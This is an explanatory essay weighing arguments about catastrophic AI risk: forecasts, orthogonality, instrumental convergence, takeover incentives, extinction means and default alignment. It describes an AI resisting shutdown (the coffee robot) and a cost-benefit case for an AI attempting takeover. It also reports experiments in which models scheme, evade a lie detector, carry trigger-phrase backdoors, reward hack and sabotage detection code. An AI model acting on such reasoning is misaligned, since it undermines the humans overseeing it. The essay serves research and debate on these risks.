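The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent). Without the assumption, the median date would be later. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since one profession that proved hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI. But the institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

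On Metaculus, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" has recently moved later. In 2020 it was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to about 2031, but in July 2026 it was October 2032. Part of the explanation may be that the system must assemble a model car, which takes a skilful robot as well as a clever program. The July forecast also predates GPT-6 Astra. On an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, Metaculus forecasters gave August 2028.

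### Do investors expect it?

Some economists prefer to look at market prices. Investors have a lot of money at stake, so if they expected AI to transform the world soon, they should be trading accordingly.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish apply this idea to interest rates in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people thought either was coming, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In the standard model, the real interest rate is

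r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth rate of consumption, and γ how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2 percent, r is 3 percent. If everyone expected growth of 30 percent, r would be 31 percent. When the paper first appeared, the US government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of about 1.5 percent.

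This makes it very unlikely that investors as a group are confident of explosive growth or extinction. It is weaker evidence about whether they think either is possible. If transformative AI would make money nearly worthless to you, because you'd be either very rich or dead, a bond is worth having only if AI doesn't arrive. A 20 percent chance that it arrives within thirty years should therefore cut the price of a thirty-year bond by about 20 percent, which raises its yield by only about 0.7 percentage points a year. Many other things move yields by that much. A 50 percent chance of arrival within ten years would add about 7 points to the yield of a ten-year bond, and investors plainly don't expect that.

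The argument also assumes that ordinary savers will share in the new wealth. A worker who expects AI to take her job has good reason to save more, and if enough workers did, their saving would push interest rates down.

Share prices are harder to interpret. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who fear doom don't bet against the market, for instance by buying put options, which pay out when prices fall. One answer is that nobody could collect after the world ended, so the trade pays only if other investors become frightened before then and before the options expire.

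The podcaster Liron Shapira offers another answer. He calculates that a believer in doom could value American shares at roughly their current price, about 20 times expected earnings. If profits grow by 14.4 percent a year but there is a 10 percent chance each year that everything ends, their expected value grows by about 3 percent a year (1.144 × 0.9 ≈ 1.03), the same as if profits grew by 3 percent in a perfectly safe world. Share prices could therefore look normal because great hopes and great fears cancel out. This argument doesn't work for interest rates, because hope and fear both push them up, and Shapira admits that Cowen "has" him there.

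Even if we could read prices perfectly, we would learn only what investors believe, and investors have been slow to react before. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, weeks after the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, and then lost a third of their value in just over a month.

### What is left of the far-off view

Few sceptics now predict that language models will keep failing a specific, simple written question. They are more likely to argue that AI is unreliable, that it is poor at open-ended work, or that institutions will be slow to use it. Robin Hanson and Yann LeCun are still sceptics. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is also a sceptic by Silicon Valley standards.

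Marcus remains the most prominent defender of the view that advanced AI is far off, but he no longer dismisses the danger. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he found Coxon's account of how the leading laboratories think about the danger disconcerting and plausible.

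Other sceptics' arguments don't depend on advanced AI being far off. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, a computer scientist who has argued that we may already have something like AGI. Kaplan still ranks extinction by AI with the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated language models, and now relies more on the claim that stories of AI doom rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate.

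## Would a highly capable machine have the motive and the means to cause a catastrophe?

In his argument from motive, Pinker grants that machines may become very capable but sees no reason why they would want to harm us. He has argued since 2015 that people who fear AI imagine a clever machine will behave like an ambitious man. Humans want status and territory because natural selection often favored ancestors who fought for them. Engineers build machines for other purposes, so a machine would want to rule the world only if somebody gave it that wish.

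The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. People have both intelligence and that drive because they descend from social primates that competed for rank. LeCun likes to contrast people with orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating each other.

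This is a good reply to films in which a computer becomes conscious and hates its makers, but a weaker one to risk advocates, who agree that intelligence and motives are separate. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker comes close to endorsing it in *Enlightenment Now*, where he insists that being smart is different from wanting something. If he is right, a machine's intelligence gives it no reason to dominate us or to care about us.

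Orthogonality implies that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but not that it is likely to have one. By itself, it removes only one reason for reassurance, the idea that any machine clever enough to threaten us would be too wise to do so.

Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine clever enough to take over the world could misread a simple instruction. If we asked it to cure cancer, it would surely know that we didn't want it to kill the patients. It probably would, but risk advocates worry that a machine will understand what we want and not be motivated by it. A tax lawyer, similarly, can understand exactly what a legislature meant by a rule and still advise his client to use the loophole.

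### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied with a thought experiment. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. There is a small chance, say 1 percent, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot is able to stop that person. Doing so raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99 to 100 percent, so it stops the person. It needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

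The robot illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep operating and gather resources. *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. A few goals, such as doing nothing, are exceptions.

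LeCun answered that the robot's interest in surviving ends when the coffee arrives. He said an engineer would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave no way to add more later. If these precautions failed, he argued, people could build a second machine solely to stop the first. He expected the specialised machine to win every time if the two had similar computing power.

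Safeguards change the robot's calculation. Suppose its designers add a penalty for stopping a person, equal to the value of half a cup of coffee. The robot will then leave the person alone, because a 1 percent better chance of delivering the coffee is worth less than the penalty. But if locking the kitchen door would also keep people away, and the designers forgot to penalize that, it will lock the door. Adding the missing penalty later may not be easy, since a robot that expects the change to make it less likely to deliver the coffee has a reason to prevent it.

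LeCun and Russell disagree more about engineering than about motive. Both can accept that a machine with a badly chosen objective would resist being switched off. LeCun thinks competent engineers will avoid such objectives as a normal part of their work, while Russell thinks avoiding them is the main difficulty.

### If goals were drawn at random

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simple example, suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We give it a random goal by assigning each of the four outcomes a value drawn independently from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value, so a machine that always picks the highest-valued outcome will stay on in three cases out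 of four.

If 99 of 100 possible outcomes require the machine to stay on, it would stay on in 99 cases out of 100. Staying on leaves more options open, so the machine's favourite outcome is more likely to be among them, whatever its goal is.

The proof doesn't depend on any particular way of drawing goals. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 of those put the highest value on being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove results of this type for a broad class of decision problems, and interpret keeping more outcomes within reach as a form of power. If the mathematics applies to real machines, Zador and LeCun are wrong to think that a drive for self-preservation has to come from evolution or a designer who put it there.

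But developers train a system rather than choosing its goals at random. If the training works, the system may rank being switched off when its operators want that above everything else, and the three other outcomes would then make no difference. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with a general version of this objection, which is that human intentions, technical limits and training data will constrain the goals of future systems. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence could therefore both be true of goals in general but be of little help in predicting the goals machines will actually have. Bales and colleagues add that anyone who thinks those goals will be more or less arbitrary should explain why more clearly than advocates have so far.

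The objection is right about what the theorem can prove, but that doesn't make the constraints reassuring, because they might push goals in the wrong direction. Companies want machines that finish long and difficult jobs, and a machine can't finish a job if someone switches it off halfway through. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces machines that resist being switched off.

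The example also assumes that the machine can pick its favourite among the three outcomes. Suppose instead that each outcome is equally likely if the machine stays on. It must then compare the value of being switched off with the average value of the other three. If we draw all the values evenly between 0 and 1, the average is higher exactly half the time, and the preference for staying on disappears. The machine in the example tends to prefer staying on because it can control what happens next, and a machine surrounded by unpredictable people may not have that control.

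The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the question in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that rational agents with randomly assigned desires still tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more options later. He finds no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources and improving oneself. He concludes that rationality alone gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. But Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results also assume random desires, so they are no better a guide to trained systems than Turner's positive ones.

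The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a machine might avoid improving itself, because it couldn't be sure that its improved successor would keep its goals. This alignment problem could slow down the sort of machine that risk advocates fear most, unless the machine solved it before humans did.

David Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. A machine can seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but very few try to take all of it. In the small example, the machine only avoids being switched off, and the mathematics doesn't show that it would also try to conquer the world. Thorstad is right that advocates need a further argument to show this.

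### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises of the case for worry true. The first premise, orthogonality, is plausible if intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, which is how Bostrom defines it. The second is that a superintelligent machine would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this is plausible only if the machine has the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. They think such a machine would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might well abandon a monstrous goal.

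Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such transformation. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in humans, it is unclear why they would rarely do so in machines.

Advocates can also avoid the problem by dropping the word "intelligence". Their argument requires a machine that is better than people at the tasks that bring power, such as hacking, making money, designing weapons and persuading people. Bales and colleagues suggest calling this "supercapability". A supercapable machine could escape control whether or not it ever asked if its goals were good. Müller and Cannon might object that a long campaign requires reconsidering one's aims, but revising a plan requires much less reflection than revising its purpose. A general, for example, can give up a siege without asking whether the war is just.

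Reflection may not lead to the values we would like, either. People who think hard about their values start from the ones they already have, so two people who start with very different values can both become more coherent without coming closer to agreement. A machine might start with values very different from those of either person.

### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, takes the risk seriously, but in 2022 she wrote *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* to find out how strong the case for it really is. She divides it into three steps:

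1. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals.
2. Those goals will probably be bad, so that a world arranged to satisfy them would be about as worthless to us as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very probably be bad.

Grace thinks "goals" may mean different things at different points in the argument. Companies have commercial reasons to build systems that get things done, but such systems don't have to pursue one aim with perfect consistency. A system could behave like an agent most of the time and still have only a set of habits, with no overall plan for the world. Joseph Carlsmith, whose reports set out the best-known version of the case for worry, replies that goals are so useful for complicated work that they may emerge in training even if nobody intends them. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people could get the benefits of advanced AI from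 systems without goals in this sense. Companies have since chosen to build agents that work towards an assigned aim for hours. Still, an agent that spends a day repairing software needn't care about anything after the repair, and Grace notes that a machine with short-term goals has much less reason to take over the world.

Grace's objection to the second step starts from a claim that risk advocates often used to make, that human values are fragile. They argued that a world that satisfied all our values except one, such as our dislike of boredom, might be horrible. Grace compares this to faces. A face without a nose wouldn't look like a face at all, but image generators include the nose because they learn what faces look like from examples, without anyone listing the parts. Perhaps machines can learn what people value in the same way, with only small errors that do little harm.

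Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unimpressed. He wanted to see whether the image that a face-recognition program scores highest would look human. Searching for that image tends to produce something very strange. Grace's defenders answered that image generators produce typical faces, which look fine, rather than searching for the highest score.

Both sides are right about the images, but they disagree about which process future AI will resemble. A machine that does what a decent person would typically do would probably be safe even if its model of human values had small errors. A machine that searches through millions of plans for the one with the best score is more likely to find a plan that scores well because of an error. Even a machine with a perfect model of our values might not act on them.

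Grace disputes the third step, arguing that people aren't dominant through individual cleverness alone. A lone genius in a forest would do badly without what other people had discovered and made. AI systems would have to compete with people who have institutions, laws and their own very good software. She also thinks the case may prove too much, because it seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from ours and can do many things that no individual can, yet haven't destroyed us.

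The comparison with corporations is useful but limited. A corporation consists of people, who think at human speed and can refuse orders, leak documents and go home at night. A company made up entirely of AI systems would lack these limits. Grace thinks that the gaps are large enough that nobody should be nearly certain of disaster, but that enough of them could turn out badly to make the risk a reasonable concern.

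### Why conflict might stop short of destruction

Suppose some powerful machines do end up with goals that conflict with ours. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc uses his comparison with states to argue that this isn't enough to show they would destroy humanity. Someone claiming that states will destroy humanity would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of people willing to use them, and he thinks an argument about AI needs one too.

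Svarc argues that instrumental convergence implies only that power is useful for many goals. Catastrophe requires a stronger claim, which he calls *Instrumental Power Risk*: for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is a machine's best way to get what it wants, all things considered, even if this destroys humanity. He observes that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. More capable machines might also have more complicated goals, such as avoiding violence or respecting certain procedures.

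A simple calculation shows what the stronger claim requires. Suppose a successful takeover is worth V to the machine, a failed one is worth nothing, and continued cooperation with people is worth v. If a takeover would succeed with probability p, the machine gains by trying only if pV > v, or p > v/V. If V is 100, a machine that already gets most of what it wants from cooperation (v = 95) gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. A machine that wants endless resources and gets very few of them from cooperation (v = 1) gains by trying at any chance above 1 percent.

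Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that future AI systems may face hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. If this lowered v from 95 to 20, a 21 percent chance of winning would be enough to make conflict worthwhile. They also question whether people could deter a far more powerful machine, which affects p. Deterrence works between states because each can hurt the other badly, and a machine that we couldn't hurt would have a p close to 1.

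They don't claim to have proved Svarc's stronger principle. Instead they ask how likely the machine is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If the answers were, say, 50, 30 and 30 percent, the chance of a catastrophe arising this way would be 4.5 percent. Instrumental convergence is only one of their reasons for doubting alignment, so they need it to lower the chance of success by only a few percentage points. They also cite experiments in which current models behaved deceptively.

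Svarc shows that conflict alone isn't enough for destruction, and Cappelen and colleagues more or less accept this. But their modest conclusion still holds despite his criticism, because it only requires that some machine, at some point, be dissatisfied enough and strong enough to try. The inequality also shows how much depends on strength, since if p is high enough, even a fairly contented machine has something to gain from a takeover, unless it actively objects to harming people.

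### Could it kill everyone?

Gary Marcus thinks that people who expect extinction have hardly considered how it would happen. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon said that our species might not be here in five years. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon. Even if they were, and were already superintelligent and impossible to unplug, one would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. Marcus says he has never seen anyone from Coxon's camp do so with any sophistication. Their scenario is in effect a war between people and machines, and he thinks they know nothing about how wars work.

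He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. *AI 2027* contains another account, and Pinker opens his November essay with a passage from it. In that passage, a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray, and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

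Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes people on both sides about whether an AI would have the means to cause a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, can easily imagine a much cleverer system tricking someone into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggested that a machine might instead use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thought such an attempt would more likely fail. He said that biological parts don't assemble themselves, and that one mistake in the temperature or the order of the steps can ruin everything. If this were easy, he argued, designing drugs would be easy too.

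A team at RAND, an American research institute, went through the possibilities more systematically, and one of its members described the work in Scientific American. The team asked whether AI could kill us all using nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would want to. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not quite impossible, and that nuclear weapons wouldn't cause it. Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people would still leave 830,000, some of them on remote islands or in submarines.

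The machine would also depend on people to run the power stations, mine the metals and replace broken chips. Until robots can do all of this, a machine that killed everyone would soon stop running, which would defeat almost any purpose it might have. This is a strong reason to doubt the prediction of extinction by 2030, though it will weaken as robots improve. It also means that instrumental convergence counts against the prediction, since a machine that wants to stay in operation has good reason to keep its maintenance workers alive.

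When asked for a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, Yudkowsky usually answers that you can be sure a grandmaster will beat you at chess without knowing which moves he will play. That is true, and demanding details can be unfair, because nobody in 1900 could have described a cyberattack. But we expect the grandmaster to win because we know the rules, we have seen thousands of his games, and both players start with the same pieces. Without his queen, he would often lose to a decent club player. A machine that starts without hands, territory or legal rights has a similar disadvantage. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If showing that a particular imagined method would fail can never count against the prediction, it is hard to see how anyone could learn that the prediction was wrong.

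There might also be many powerful machines, some of them aligned with human interests. LeCun was relying on this when he proposed a second machine to stop the first. Cappelen and colleagues offer a very simple model in which having many machines helps. Suppose that each superintelligent AI has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60 percent chance of survival. If there are thousands and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones end up with about 60 percent of the world's resources, and we survive. Most of us would rather have 60 percent of the resources for certain than a 60 percent chance of having them all. But Cappelen and colleagues also explain that the model could fail if the machines fought instead of bargaining, if the aligned ones were weaker because alignment reduced their performance, or if destroying humanity were so easy that defenders couldn't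 prevent it.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The commentator Richard Hanania argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, so a machine far cleverer than any person might be only a little more powerful than a clever person. He suspects that arguments about IQ have gotten people used to ranking every creature and machine on one scale of intelligence.

Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful ten-year-old can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Chess programs, however, kept improving long after they had passed the world champion, and each new generation beats the last. The question for Hanania is whether the activities that bring power are more like chess or noughts and crosses.

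The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) gives a historical reason to expect little from intelligence alone. In the 1940s the United States gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80 percent went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that made uranium and plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that scientists were essential to making the bomb but couldn't have made it alone.

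But the 4 percent share of the cost is a poor measure of how much the scientists mattered, because the rest of the money would not have produced a bomb without their work. The example does show that the physicists needed a government willing to build factories for them. A machine would need to find an equivalent, by earning money, breaking into computers, or persuading people who already have power. Some weapons need far less industry than a bomb, which is why discussions of AI and extinction so often return to disease.

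The article also argues, much as Tom Reed does, that AI does best where feedback is quick and clear, and less well where results are slow or messy, as in curing cancer. Unfortunately, hacking gives quick, clear feedback.

Noah Smith thinks that in some sense we already have a test of what more intelligence does. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes machines that solve famous mathematical problems in a world that has barely changed. People still commute and collect their pay, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. Smith mentions Hanania's explanation, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, and another, that regulations, habits and similar frictions keep people from using it.

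If intelligence has little effect even when nothing obstructs it, a hostile machine would be weak. But if people are the bottleneck, because managers hesitate and regulators take their time, the calm of the past few years is much weaker evidence about a machine that didn't wait for permission. It is also little evidence about systems much more capable than today's. We don't yet have the evidence to choose between these explanations, and both are probably true of some activities.

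Diminishing returns can also be decisive in a contest, because the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides. A runner who doubles his training time might gain only half a second, but half a second can win the Olympic 100 metres.

### Losing control without dying out

Most of these doubts about means concern extinction, but many people who warn about AI risk don't insist that everyone would die. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether this would kill everyone. A permanent loss of human control would also be an existential catastrophe, and a machine could bring that about while leaving billions of people alive.

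This would be easier in several ways. The machine wouldn't have to reach people on the most remote islands, and it could leave people to run the power stations. It might not need to be much cleverer than we are. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so many merely capable systems could gain a great deal of power if they cooperated. People might also hand power over to AI. An army might let AI control its drones because they fly better that way, and a company might let AI manage its money. Each decision could be sensible from the point of view of those making it, but after enough of them, people might no longer be able to reverse them.

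Marcus's article doesn't address this possibility, because he is answering a claim about everyone being dead by 2030. He thinks talk of doom has helped to concentrate power in a few AI companies, which he considers a serious danger in itself. Hanania's argument applies to a violent seizure of power, since that would also be difficult for a machine that gained little from its intelligence. It is weaker against a gradual transfer, in which we give the machine its power.

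When advocates retreat from predicting extinction to predicting loss of control, their claim becomes easier to believe but also vaguer. Some versions of it, such as competent rule by AI that leaves private life alone, are much less bad than others. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has raised a worse possibility, in which people survive in large numbers but competition with AI for resources keeps them permanently poor. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this situation would be stable. They ask why machines that had pushed people down to bare subsistence in a competition for resources would stop there.

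## Do today's training methods produce safe behaviour by default?

Researchers have to study trained systems to find out which goals training produces, because they can't work this out from theories about what an arbitrary agent would want. Language models mostly do what their developers intend, and some researchers who have studied them expect much more capable models to do the same.

The view is older than ChatGPT. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Asya Bergal, 2020) describes conversations that AI Impacts held in 2019 with five researchers who were fairly optimistic about advanced AI: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, estimated about a 90 percent chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention.

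All five expected AI to improve gradually. Shah argued that systems would then fail in small ways before any failure could threaten extinction, and that researchers would learn from the small failures. Christiano thought optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about whether trying many things and fixing what breaks would be good enough. Gleave worried that the field cared more about flashy results than reliability. Bergal was struck by how little of the reasoning was technical. Whether developers fix the cause of a fault or just patch over it is partly a question for economists and sociologists.

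In his 2026 essay *2023*, Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, similarly rejects the idea that a single model could change the world too fast for people to respond. *Alignment By Default*, a forum post from 2020, explains how ordinary methods might produce aligned AI, but gives this about a 10 percent chance.

Optimists have since added more technical arguments. Put together, their case runs roughly like this:

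1. Developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a network, which gives them far more control over it than parents have over a child.
2. Training favours models that simply do what it rewards over models that only pretend to.
3. Models learn what people value from text, before they are capable enough to be dangerous.
4. Capability grows gradually, so developers can correct failures as they appear, and each generation of models can help to supervise the next.
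5. So ordinary training will keep even very capable AI aligned.

Much of this comes from *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent.

Most optimists expect that making a model safe will take a good deal of routine work to fix the faults that turn up.

### Reading and adjusting the weights

Developers train a network by *gradient descent*. A computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the network's score, then nudges every weight in the direction that improves the score. Parents can't adjust a child's brain this way. Pope and Belrose point out that they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and that most children turn out fairly decent anyway. A developer can also wipe a model's memory and put it through the same situation a thousand times, changing one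 detail at a time, which no psychologist can do with a person.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that developers have this access to a model's weights but thinks it falls well short of understanding. He says it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a model answers "apple" and not "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitched left in thin air could explain the fault much sooner. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* similarly argues that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but that researchers are making slow progress in interpreting them.

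Developers can sometimes use a model's internals without fully understanding them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), cites an experiment in which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a detector to recognise lies from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for answers that the detector classified as honest. Lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. Garriga-Alonso is impressed that the model didn't learn to fool the detector, but Cundy and Gleave also found that when the detector missed too many lies, some models did learn to evade it, and then lied more than 85 percent of the time.

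Pope and Belrose make the stronger claim that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the parts of the network that held it could instead help raise the model's training score. Mikhail Samin (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that if a model has a goal unrelated to people and understands that it must score well in training to achieve it later, it will give the same answers as a model whose goal is to help. Gradient descent will make it better at scoring well but won't push it towards a different goal, because changing the goal wouldn't raise the score.

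Both points are sound, and their relative weight depends on how much of a model's capacity a hidden plan uses. If a model had to think about its plan all the time, it would have less capacity left for the task, and training would probably remove the plan. But a model might not need to do this, just as an employee who intends to rob his firm one day doesn't need to think about it while he does the accounts.

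Byrnes also doubts that the argument would apply to an AI that kept learning as it worked, as brains do. People can keep a secret wish for years without their experience erasing it. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument depends on AGI resembling a language model. In Belrose's view, it holds as long as developers adjust the weights directly. Developers can also let a model keep learning during tests and see what happens, Belrose argued.

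### Are there more ways to be a schemer?

A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training only so that it can gain power later for its own purposes. One reason to expect schemers, given by Joseph Carlsmith, is that more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour. A model that scores well without scheming must have quite specific goals, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

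Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of this argument. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums, each adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer the remaining sums is 19,999 multiplied by itself nearly 100 million times. Almost all of these are badly wrong. If counting them predicted what a network learns, this one should have failed on sums it hadn't seen, but it generalised.

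Ordinary training finds networks that work well on new data, even though bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Some of these had weights very similar to those of the good networks.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, under which we treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. This works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide models into schemers and non-schemers, we get a 50 percent chance that a model is a schemer.

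Counting alone can't tell us how likely scheming is, but the success of trained networks on new problems is weaker evidence against scheming than it seems. Developers detect a network that has merely memorised its training data by testing it on new data, and they spent decades finding training methods that produce networks that pass this test. A schemer would pass it too, because it would try to give good answers whenever it thought someone was checking. The parody therefore defeats Carlsmith's argument but doesn't show how likely scheming is.

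Belrose and Pope also offer positive reasons to doubt that training produces schemers. Networks tend to learn functions in which a small change in input produces only a small change in output, whereas a schemer has to behave very differently when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with bad behaviour. This tendency may make scheming less likely, but it doesn't prevent scheming, because experimenters have trained models to behave well until a particular phrase appears and badly afterwards.

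Their deeper objection is to the idea that a model has a "true" goal hidden behind its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They think this has no precise answer, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That view is sensible for frogs in a pond, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet, so the difference between flies and black dots matters a great deal once the frog's surroundings change. Risk advocates worry that a model's surroundings will change when it becomes powerful enough to do things it could never have done in training.

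### Learning values from text

In 2019 it was hard to see how anyone would teach a machine human values, when some of the most impressive systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that language models changed this, because a model that learns to predict human writing also learns a lot about what people value. Pope and Belrose argue that values can't be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They also argue that a model that learned morality first would want to stay moral as it became more capable.

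Samin agrees that a clever machine would easily understand human values but argues, as advocates do in reply to Pinker, that it might not share them.

So far the evidence supports the optimists on this point. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, and he remains very worried about future models. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that if he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would endorse on full reflection and those of a typical person, he would probably choose the model's. In early 2024, he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up training on text would by itself cause a catastrophic alignment problem. He has since lowered this to 1 to 5 percent.

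However, a model trained on human writing learns about bad characters as well as good ones, and can write convincing lines for a nurse or a poisoner. Further training determines which character it usually plays, and several experiments have shown that this training can bring out a bad one by accident.

### Experiments in which models behaved badly

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave people, while the original model almost never did.

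When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the extra training no longer had this effect, so insecure code alone didn't cause it. The model apparently learned from the original examples that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users, and it behaved that way in other contexts too. The researchers also trained a version that gave disturbing answers only when a trigger phrase was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

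Optimists can draw some comfort from this experiment. If bad behaviour on one task spreads to others, good behaviour may spread too, in which case developers won't have to train a model separately for every situation. But this spread also means that a small mistake in the training data can have large effects in situations that nobody thought to test.

The researchers in that experiment chose the bad examples deliberately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the same thing could happen in ordinary training. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program appear to pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid's team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming exercises from Anthropic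 that were vulnerable to them.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12 percent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

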